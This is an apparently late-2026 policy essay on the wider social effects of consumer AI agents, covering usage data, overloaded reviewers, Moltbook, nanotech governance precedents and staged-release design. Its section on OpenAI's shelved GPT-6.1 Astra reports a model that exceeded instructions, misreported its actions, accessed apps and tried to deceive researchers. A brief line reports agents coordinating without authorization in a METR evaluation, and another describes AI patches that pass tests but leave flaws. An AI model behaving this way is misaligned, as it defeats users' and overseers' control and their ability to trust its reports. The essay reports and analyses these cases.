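In September, OpenAI also launched personal agents, called Dots, for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that Dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers to its cheaper Plus plan and extended them to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland.

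OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a task that could have a higher-order effect. A Dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and requests a refund once the user approves. Stores can presumably afford such policies because few customers check prices again after buying. If agents checked for everyone, stores might drop the policies. Agents could also raise prices for people who don't use them. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. A seller might recover that fee by charging all its customers more.

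Too few people use consumer agents for most such effects to be visible yet. Suppose that in one city, diners without agents cancel 10 percent of their bookings and diners with agents cancel 20 percent. If agents make 3 percent of all bookings, the city's cancellation rate rises from 10 to 10.3 percent, which is too small a change for any restaurant to notice.

### What people ask agents to do

The first large study of a consumer agent covered Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, analyzed hundreds of millions of requests from July to October 2025. They counted a request as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another program, such as a calendar. They used software to classify all the agentic requests made by a random sample of 100,000 people who had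 used the agent.

Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing email made up 36 percent of these requests, learning and research 21 percent, media 16 percent and shopping 10 percent. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9 percent. Early users weigh heavily in these figures, because the average person in the first group to receive Comet made nine times as many agentic requests as the average person who joined after it opened to everyone.

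Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls by agents that the company's customers built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running code or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified 73 percent of the calls as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8 percent as irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

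That last figure is less reassuring than it looks. If an agent holds three tables and cancels two, its user can undo everything it did, but the restaurant may be unable to fill the cancelled tables. Anthropic lists restaurant reservations among small, well-defined tasks that call for little autonomy, which is fair for one reservation but doesn't account for the combined effect of thousands.

Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its agent for programmers. New users let it work without asking them to approve each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still paying attention. Participants in Stanford's forum asked for approval buttons, but people who use an agent every day may turn them off.

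The use of agents at work is growing quickly from a small base. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Codex had more than five times as many weekly users in June 2026 as in January. Among people active on ChatGPT or Codex, fewer than 1 percent of those with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with 17.3 percent of those with business accounts. More than a tenth of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025. Colleagues or clients presumably have to read some of that output, but the study measured only how much the employees produced.

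### People the logs leave out

Usage logs cover the people who instruct agents but mostly omit those who deal with the results. When a student asks Comet to help with an exercise, the record ends before a teacher marks the answer. LinkedIn accounted for 9 percent of Comet's agentic requests, but the logs don't show how recruiters responded to the messages. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not directly examine downstream effects.

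The companies' data also leave out many users. Perplexity excluded business and government accounts, people who had opted out of having their data kept for training, and requests in private mode. Anthropic could not link separate tool calls from its customers into complete tasks, so it could see that an agent had sent a message but not why. It also could not always tell real actions from tests. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that existing studies focus on American platforms and offer little evidence about Chinese ones.

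Websites could fill part of this gap if they knew which visitors were agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that a site may have no relationship with an agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Similarly, a restaurant's booking site can't count agents' cancellations separately if it mistakes the agents for diners.

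The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Yang and colleagues ended their study on October 22, 2025, because Perplexity began releasing a much-improved agent the next day.

### More papers than reviewers can read

The clearest effects so far have appeared where a small group has to check what many others produce. AI has made it easier to write a research paper, a security report or a job application, but somebody still has to judge whether each one is good. A few thousand productive users can overload the reviewers long before agents are common among the general public.

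STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its organizers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without limits. They introduced new rules, and in November 2026 STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports similar increases at other conferences. Submissions to SODA, which covers algorithms, rose by 50 percent in a year, and those to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000.

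The organizers blamed generative AI in general, not agents in particular. AI is by far the most likely explanation, because STOC's total had been steady for two years before it doubled, and several conferences grew sharply at the same time. But the organizers did not measure how many authors had used AI, and submissions can grow for other reasons. They complained that authors can now submit a result without understanding it well enough to answer questions at the conference. The new papers are not necessarily wrong, since AI has solved many important open problems this year.

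STOC's rules make it harder to submit papers. STOC limited each author to five papers, required authors to give their names, and asked for a 20- to 30-minute video of an author explaining the work. It treats papers without a video by November 16 as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be below 1,665. Reviewers may use AI to check proofs and earlier work, which should save them some time.

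The remedy also creates work. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would run for almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, though reviewers don't have to watch them. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow expected the videos to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, but worried that they would put authors who are not native English speakers at a disadvantage. The five-paper limit could also hurt students whose adviser is involved in many projects, even if they had nothing to do with the flood of papers.

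### More security flaws than maintainers can fix

Agents are more directly involved in searching for security flaws, because a model can examine a program's code over many steps with little supervision. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model for this purpose. The company also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of those flaws.

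VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's ledger, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. VulnCheck sells security products, and its comparison overstates the backlog because most of the findings had not yet been reported to the software's maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a better basis for comparison. It says maintainers had received reports of 4,866 flaws in addition to the 217 that were fixed, which means they had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them, compared with 0.6 percent of all findings.

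The true number of fixes is probably higher than the ledger shows. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without recording it there. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects without the security staff that large companies have. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to read all 34 published reports, and rejected 19 because they did not consider the problems vulnerabilities.

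In January 2026, the curl project stopped paying cash rewards for reports of flaws after people sent in many worthless reports written with AI. The change removed a reason to send bad reports, but also the reward for finding real flaws.

AI could reduce the backlog if it repaired flaws as well as it finds them. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two models on fixing six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without also changing how the program behaved. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Companies have since released stronger models, and if those write reliable repairs, the backlog could shrink quickly. At present, a skilled person has to check the repair as well as the report.

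### Letters, hypotheses and surveys

Job applications offer the best evidence about how the people doing the checking respond. In 2025 Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye studied Freelancer.com after it introduced an AI tool for writing cover letters. Applicants with access to the tool wrote letters that fit the job better and received more replies. But across the site, the correlation between how well a letter fit the job and whether it got a reply fell by 51 percent, and employers paid more attention to applicants' past work.

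The same data therefore show both a first-order benefit to users and a higher-order effect on all applicants. Both came from a writing tool rather than an agent, since people still chose which jobs to apply for. An agent that also chose the jobs and submitted the applications would add another problem by greatly increasing the number of applications.

Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert used data from the same site to estimate what would happen if letters no longer revealed anything about ability. In their model, employers hired people in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and people in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Because these figures come from a simulation based on past hiring, they are weaker evidence than the observed fall in the letters' value. The simulation also doesn't account for employers finding a better way to judge ability.

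Scientists report a similar bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. This survey, too, covered AI in general. The consequences are milder than for curl's maintainers, because scientists can discard their own weak ideas without asking anyone else to read them.

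Researchers who run online surveys have to check whether respondents are answering for themselves. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes tests of three browser agents in February 2026. Perplexity's agent completed a simple survey in all ten attempts, but the survey software registered its answers as pasted, which gives researchers a way to detect it. Usage limits and subscription costs still made copying answers from a chatbot more practical for dishonest respondents, so agents were probably not yet the main problem. If agents become cheaper and harder to detect, surveys will become less reliable for studying the effects of AI, including those of agents.

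### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and seemed to offer a chance to watch agents interact on a large scale. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion and declared hostility toward humanity, and the story spread around the world. An early study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), described the site as having no human users in the interaction loop.

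Other researchers soon found that people were behind much of the activity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cited a security firm's discovery that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Li then tried to estimate how often people were telling their agents when to post. Many Moltbook agents wake up on a schedule, such as every four hours, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured how irregular each agent's posting was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours score about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, score about 1.4.

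| Score | Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 agents with at least five posts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Probably autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Probably influenced by a person | 54.8% |

Li traced six of the phenomena that had attracted attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of all comments.

The percentages in the table are rough. An unreliable server can also make an agent post irregularly. Li looked for support in the content of the posts and in the owners' profiles, but neither was associated with the timing scores. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, provided better support. Agents with irregular timing made up 88 percent of those that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 37 percent overall. But the shutdown also left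 a long gap in the record of every agent that posted before and after it, which would make a regular agent look irregular unless the analysis allowed for the gap.

An agent that posts on a regular schedule may not be deciding for itself what to write. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. Ten months after the launch, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) still concluded that public records alone could not show how far the agents acted on their own.

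There was also less interaction than the headlines suggested. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that in the first three and a half days, 93.5 percent of comments received no reply and 34.1 percent of messages were exact copies of widely shared templates. The most obvious higher-order effect was a 1,800 percent rise in the price of a related cryptocurrency as people reacted to the site.

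Later data are more useful for studying interaction. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.5 million posts and comments up to June 2026. Among 30,076 agents that posted steadily, each agent's writing became less varied over the weeks and slightly more like that of other agents. These changes fit the concern that copies of a few models will make the same choices, although the study had no comparison group of agents that never read one another's posts. The agents that stayed original tended to have owners who kept giving them new and unusual material, but the evidence about owners comes from only 11 interviews and a survey of 53 people.

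Moltbook provides little evidence that agents organize themselves when left alone, but they can do so in other settings. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents in an evaluation had coordinated in ways nobody had authorized.

### Which effects had someone described?

Michael Spence's 1973 work on signaling explains the decline of the cover letter. He showed that an employer can learn about applicants from a signal, such as a degree, if capable people can obtain it more easily than others. When AI makes a good letter equally easy for everyone to produce, employers can no longer use it to distinguish between applicants.

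Reviewers in other fields had also received many AI-written submissions, though on a smaller scale. Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine, temporarily closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving hundreds of stories written with AI. In January 2024 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the software project curl, complained that AI-written security reports took longer to dismiss because they looked plausible. Anyone who knew of these two cases could have expected a surge of research papers once AI could write acceptable ones. Guston and Sarewitz had proposed using case studies of comparable innovations to anticipate such effects.

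Such precedents help predict the direction of an effect more than its size or timing. STOC's organizers had recent figures from other conferences and had already decided to restrict submissions, yet the total still exceeded the range they expected. The precedents also did not show which remedy would work. Clarkesworld closed submissions, curl stopped paying for bug reports, and STOC asked for videos, but nobody has compared the results.

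### Learning from staged releases

In most of these cases, researchers can only compare the numbers before and after AI became widely available. That comparison is fairly convincing evidence of AI's effect when submissions double in a year, but it would not show whether AI caused a small change in restaurant cancellations, which also vary with the weather, prices and tourism.

Companies often release agents in stages, and researchers could use the delays to separate the effects of agents from other causes. Pro subscribers in New York could use Dots from September 2026, but subscribers in London apparently had to wait until December. Muse's first 10 million accounts were in the United States and Canada. If restaurant cancellations rose in New York during the autumn but not in London, and the two cities had followed similar trends before, agents would be a plausible cause. Researchers could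 not easily separate the effects of Dots from those of Muse, and with so few users they would need records from thousands of restaurants to detect any effect.

This method works best for effects that appear within months. The shift toward past work on Freelancer.com makes it harder for beginners to get a first job, and the damage to their careers might take five or ten years to show. By then, people in London would probably use agents as much as people in New York, so comparing the two cities would no longer help.

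## How early warnings could change deployment decisions

Comparing New York with London might show that agents are harming restaurants, but the finding will change nothing unless someone has the authority and a reason to act on it. Nanotechnology regulators received plenty of warnings, but whether they acted depended largely on what existing laws required of companies.

### A voluntary program at the EPA

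In January 2008, after two and a half years of consultation, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began by inviting companies to describe the nanomaterials they made, imported or used. In a second, more demanding part of the program, it asked them to sponsor new safety tests. The agency contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations.

By December 2008, 29 companies and associations had described 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to the testing, according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). The agency compared these materials with two public lists, including the consumer inventory kept by the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, and concluded that companies had not reported about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Some submissions contained no data on hazards or exposure.

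EPA still considered the program a success because it had obtained information it would not otherwise have had within a year. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* took the opposite view. The agency learned from the companies that took part and found several that should already have filed legal notices, but a company with a worrying test result had little reason to volunteer it.

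### Why the legal category mattered

EPA had more power over substances that the law classed as new. A manufacturer had to notify the agency before making one, and the agency could then restrict its uses, limit releases or require gloves and respirators. In October 2008 EPA stated that carbon nanotubes were a different substance from graphite, so they needed this review. EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* reports more than 160 such notices for nanomaterials since 2005.

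Toxicologists had warned about both nanotubes and nanoscale titanium dioxide, but only the warning about nanotubes reached an official who had to make a decision before production began. Titanium dioxide was already on the official list of chemicals, so a manufacturer could sell a nanoscale version without this review.

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged EPA to complete two rules that would narrow this gap. One would have required companies to notify EPA before putting nanomaterials to significant new uses. EPA sent a draft to the White House budget office that November, but the review was still going on in June 2014, and EPA never issued the rule. The other required companies to report what they already knew about production, exposure and safety. EPA finished it in January 2017, after CNS-ASU had closed. *Report Your Nanoscale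 Materials* (Chemical Processing, 2017) called it "a ten-year effort". Companies have to report only once for each form of a material, and EPA then decides whether to take further action.

Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, reviewed nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology and traced much of the difficulty to American laws of the 1970s. The 1976 chemicals law let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without systematic testing and allowed companies to keep much of their data confidential. Bosso expected no fundamental reform without a crisis. Congress amended the law in June 2016, weeks after the journal accepted the article, but the amendments did not single out nanomaterials.

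Strong evidence of harm doesn't guarantee action. In *Innovative and responsible governance of nanotechnology for societal development*, Roco and colleagues (2011) recall that the EPA tried to ban asbestos from products in 1989, when its dangers were well known. Two years later, a federal court overturned the ban because it found the agency's scientific justification insufficient.

### European labels and registers

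European cosmetics companies have to notify the European Commission six months before they sell a product containing nanomaterials, and include a toxicological profile. According to CosmeticOBS, a cosmetics information service, they must also put "nano" in brackets after the ingredient's name. The advance notice is probably more useful than the label, because officials can ask questions while the company can still change the product.

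The European Parliament also wanted a register of nanomaterials on the market. The Commission decided against a mandatory one and in 2017 launched an information website instead. RIVM's *A critical look at European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials* predicted that the site would do little to reduce uncertainty about safety, since nobody had to register. France, Belgium, Denmark, Sweden and Norway set up mandatory registers of their own. *A European nano-registry as a reliable database for quantitative risk assessment* (Pavlicek, Part and colleagues, 2021) found that these registers differ in thresholds and exemptions, which makes their data hard to compare.

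These rules covered the materials themselves. No similar process brought social findings into decisions, and the 2003 Act did not require anyone to act on them. Philbrick concluded in *Operationalizing Anticipatory Governance* that the relevant US institutions generally had no systematic way to use foresight in making policy. Congress could have required an agency to answer each major finding in writing within 90 days, saying what it would change or why it would change nothing. Officials could still have made poor decisions, but their answers would have recorded the warnings they rejected.

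### Wildavsky's case for resilience

It may sometimes be better to wait until harm appears before acting. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. He contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, with resilience, the capacity to recover from harm that nobody foresaw. People who demand proof of safety before any trial lose the knowledge that trials produce. They also spend money on dangers that never arrive instead of on things that help in almost any emergency, such as hospitals and scientific knowledge.

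Suppose an agency lists 20 possible harms from a technology, each of which would cost $1 million to prevent. Only two of the harms will occur, but nobody knows which, and each would cost $5 million to repair. Preventing all 20 costs $20 million and waiting costs $10 million, so Wildavsky would wait. But if each repair costs $15 million because people have come to depend on the technology, waiting costs $30 million and prevention is cheaper.

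Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it. Long carbon nanotubes nearly meet that standard, but self-replicating machines did not come close, and a government that had prepared for them in 2000 would have wasted its money so far.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and changing how organizations operate. Because they expect the large economic effects to take decades, they think societies will have time to notice and correct problems. They recommend measures that would be useful under many forecasts, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better evidence about how people use AI. They also warn that restricting powerful AI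 to a few companies could make society more fragile, since a failure at one of them would affect everybody.

Most of these measures have to be in place before the harm occurs, so this isn't an argument for doing nothing. AI's abilities have since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, while consumer agents still have few regular users. But a particular institution can be harmed before adoption is widespread. Submissions to STOC, for example, doubled in a year because of the actions of a few hundred researchers.

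### When correction comes too late

Trial and error works only if somebody notices the error while it is still easy to correct. STOC's organizers had new rules in place within months. They could count submissions, they controlled the rules, and they faced the problem again every year. Correction is harder when beginners can't get a first freelance job because employers no longer trust letters. Nobody counts the jobs that beginners didn't get, no single body controls hiring, and a reform ten years later would not give them back the lost experience.

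| | Favors correcting later | Favors acting beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Time until the effect shows** | Weeks or months | Years |
| **Records** | Somebody already counts it | Nobody would notice |
| **Reversal** | A software update or new rule undoes most of the harm | People lose careers or services close |
| **Authority** | One body can change the rules | Many parties have to agree |
| **Knowledge** | Many imagined harms, little evidence for any of them | A specific mechanism with precedents |

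Many effects of agents fall partly in each column, so a sensible response is to start modest measurement early and decide in advance what result would lead to stronger action.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reach a similar position from the user's side. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She would save no time if she approved every action, but if she reviewed only overall patterns, she might discover a problem after the damage was done. They propose that she set rules, values and escalation conditions before the agent starts, inspect its records afterward, and revise the rules.

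Escalation conditions, like an approval button, give one user better control over one agent but do little about the effects of many agents interacting. Someone who can see what all the agents do together, such as a developer or a booking site, would need escalation conditions too.

### Levers for agents

Participants in CSET's workshop sorted the possible responses to agents into better measurement, technical guardrails and legal guardrails. They also noted that tools that make agents more visible may reduce users' privacy. As of late 2026, several of these responses exist, but most of them suit single, identifiable failures better than gradual social effects.

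Staged release is the most familiar option. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months in 2019 because it was concerned about misuse. Its staged release of Dots in 2026 had other aims. A staged release protects bystanders only if the company measures its effects on them and has agreed beforehand on a point at which it will stop.

**Agent identification** would make such measurements much easier. In *AI Agents*, Shamir (2024) compares a proposed agent ID to a serial number or passport. It could record an agent's documentation, its past incidents and any agents that created it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues extend the idea to shared systems outside the agent. Together, these systems would link an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, govern how agents deal with one another, and detect and undo harmful actions. A booking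 site with this infrastructure could count agents' cancellations separately and limit the number of tables held for each person.

Companies have built parts of a system for identifying shopping agents. In October 2025, Visa introduced a protocol that lets a shop recognize an approved agent by its cryptographic signature. The next month, Amazon threatened and then sued Perplexity over its Comet agent, which did not identify itself. Identification has limited value as long as agents can get the same service without it.

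Existing laws cover incident reporting but define incidents narrowly. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI deals with catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. Two thousand canceled restaurant bookings would not count under either law. A developer could instead publish monthly rates, such as cancellations per 100 bookings, which would reveal a trend even when no single event qualified as an incident. EPA's experience suggests that few companies would do this unless they had to.

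Researchers have better access to data on large online platforms than on agents. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Booking.com is one of these platforms, but a researcher who wanted its cancellation records would have to show that the subject fell within the Act's list of risks.

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm that a victim can prove. Shamir expected the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive to play an important part, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, such as the income a restaurant loses when a table sits empty. Small losses are also hard to pursue. If agents cost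 each of 500 restaurants $200, the total is $100,000, but an owner is unlikely to hire a lawyer over $200.

Specific laws can deal with a narrow problem once it becomes visible. In December 2024, New York State banned services from listing or selling restaurant reservations without the restaurant's permission, after resellers had used bots to take popular tables. Legislators had an obvious target and the support of restaurants. The law probably doesn't cover an agent that holds three tables for its own user, because that agent sells nothing.

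### What company frameworks and the AI Act cover

Company safety frameworks mainly concern severe misuse and loss of control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a harm must be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, among other conditions. A gradual loss of entry-level work would not qualify, even if it affected millions of people. The 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also concentrated on dangerous capabilities, though Google DeepMind's included large-scale manipulation.

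The scope is this narrow partly because a company can test before release whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but can't observe how employers will respond to it. A framework that tried to cover every social change might also weaken its strictest commitments. But the narrow scope means that a developer can follow its framework fully without ever measuring a higher-order effect.

The EU's AI Act is broader on paper, since its definition of systemic risk from general-purpose models includes negative effects on "society as a whole". Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, they should consider such effects, but the only four risks they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They have considerable discretion over whether to examine anything else.

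The Act's rules for high-risk systems apply according to a system's intended use. They cover software that employers use to filter job applications, but not an agent that sends out a hundred applications for its user. An ordinary restaurant-booking agent isn't on the high-risk list either. A separate rule requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, which would help a receptionist who takes an agent's call but would not reduce the number of calls.

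### The release OpenAI stopped

Companies can cancel a release over safety concerns. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its Codex agent in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason.

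OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of specific behavior. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that in tests the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help, so shelving the model meant giving up those expected gains.

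This is better evidence of influence than a company's promise to consider test results. But the tests concerned the model's own conduct, which OpenAI could observe before anyone outside the company used the model, whereas congestion can occur even when every agent follows its instructions and reports honestly. OpenAI also controlled the tests, the standard and the decision. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the interruption was short.

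### Illustration: releasing an appointment-booking agent in stages

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company wants to release an agent that books medical appointments in a region with 500 clinics. Each clinic has 1,000 appointments a month, and patients cancel 80 of them at short notice. The clinic can fill up to 100 such openings a month from its waiting list. Any further late cancellations leave doctors idle while other patients wait.

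Suppose the agent holds several appointments while its user decides, and users cancel 20 percent of its bookings late as a result. When agents make 1 percent of bookings, a clinic has about 81 late cancellations a month instead of 80, and nobody notices. At 10 percent, the clinic has 92 and can still fill those slots. At 50 percent, it has 140, and 40 slots go unused.

If agents make half of all bookings and other patients behave as before, the clinic stays within the limit of 100 late cancellations only if agent users cancel no more than 12 percent of their bookings late. The company can therefore use 12 percent as the threshold for the first stage.

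| Stage | Measure | Threshold | Action if crossed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1% of bookings, one month** | Late cancellations among agents' bookings | Above 12% | Allow one held appointment per user and repeat the stage | The developer's release board |
| **10%, three months** | Waiting time for patients who book by phone, compared with areas without the agent | More than one day longer | Accept no new users until waiting times recover | A panel of clinics, patients and researchers, which the developer has agreed by contract to obey |
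| **50%, one year** | Share of clinics that demand deposits, block agents or close phone lines, compared with areas without the agent | More than 5 percentage points higher | Stop growth and change the booking rules with the clinics | The regional health authority |
| **General release** | Late cancellations, waiting times and clinics' responses, every quarter | More than 100 late cancellations per clinic, or waits a day longer than before release | Set one limit for every company's agents | The regional health authority |

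In the first month, agents make about 5,000 bookings across the 500 clinics, enough to measure their cancellation rate to within about one percentage point. The company finds a rate of 20 percent and has to change the agent, although no clinic has complained. Once the agent holds only one appointment per user, the rate falls to 9 percent and the second stage can begin.

The calculation could be wrong, because later users may cancel more often than early ones and clinics may change how they take bookings. The later stages therefore include direct measurements of waiting times and clinics' responses. The developer should publish the thresholds before the first stage, since a company with paying customers will be tempted to explain away a bad result. People other than the developer gradually take over the decisions, because more of the harm falls on patients and clinics that never chose the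 agent.

Competition would strain this plan. Suppose a rival releases an agent with no limit on held appointments and it soon makes 40 percent of bookings, while the first company's agent still makes only 10 percent. Each clinic then has about 129 late cancellations a month (80 from the rival's users, 9 from the first company's and 40 from everyone else), and waiting times rise across the region.

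If the rival operates everywhere, areas with and without the first company's agent suffer equally, so the second-stage comparison shows no problem and the first company may continue. A threshold based on total waiting time would detect the harm but stop the first company rather than the rival, and the first company's customers could then switch to the rival. As with the restaurant agents, the more considerate company may lose customers either way.

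Frequent model releases also complicate a year-long stage. Gangwar notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna within one month, so the stage could outlast several versions of the model behind the agent. The company could repeat the one-month check for each new version while it kept tracking the clinics' slower responses, but a rival that skipped the check would be selling its new version a month earlier.

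The companies could agree to limit held appointments, but competition authorities might object to such a deal between rivals, and a newcomer could ignore it. The clinics' shared booking system is better placed to set a limit because it could allow each patient one held appointment, whichever agent they used, if it could verify the patient's identity. The health authority could require every clinic to use that rule, and neither company would then lose customers by following it.
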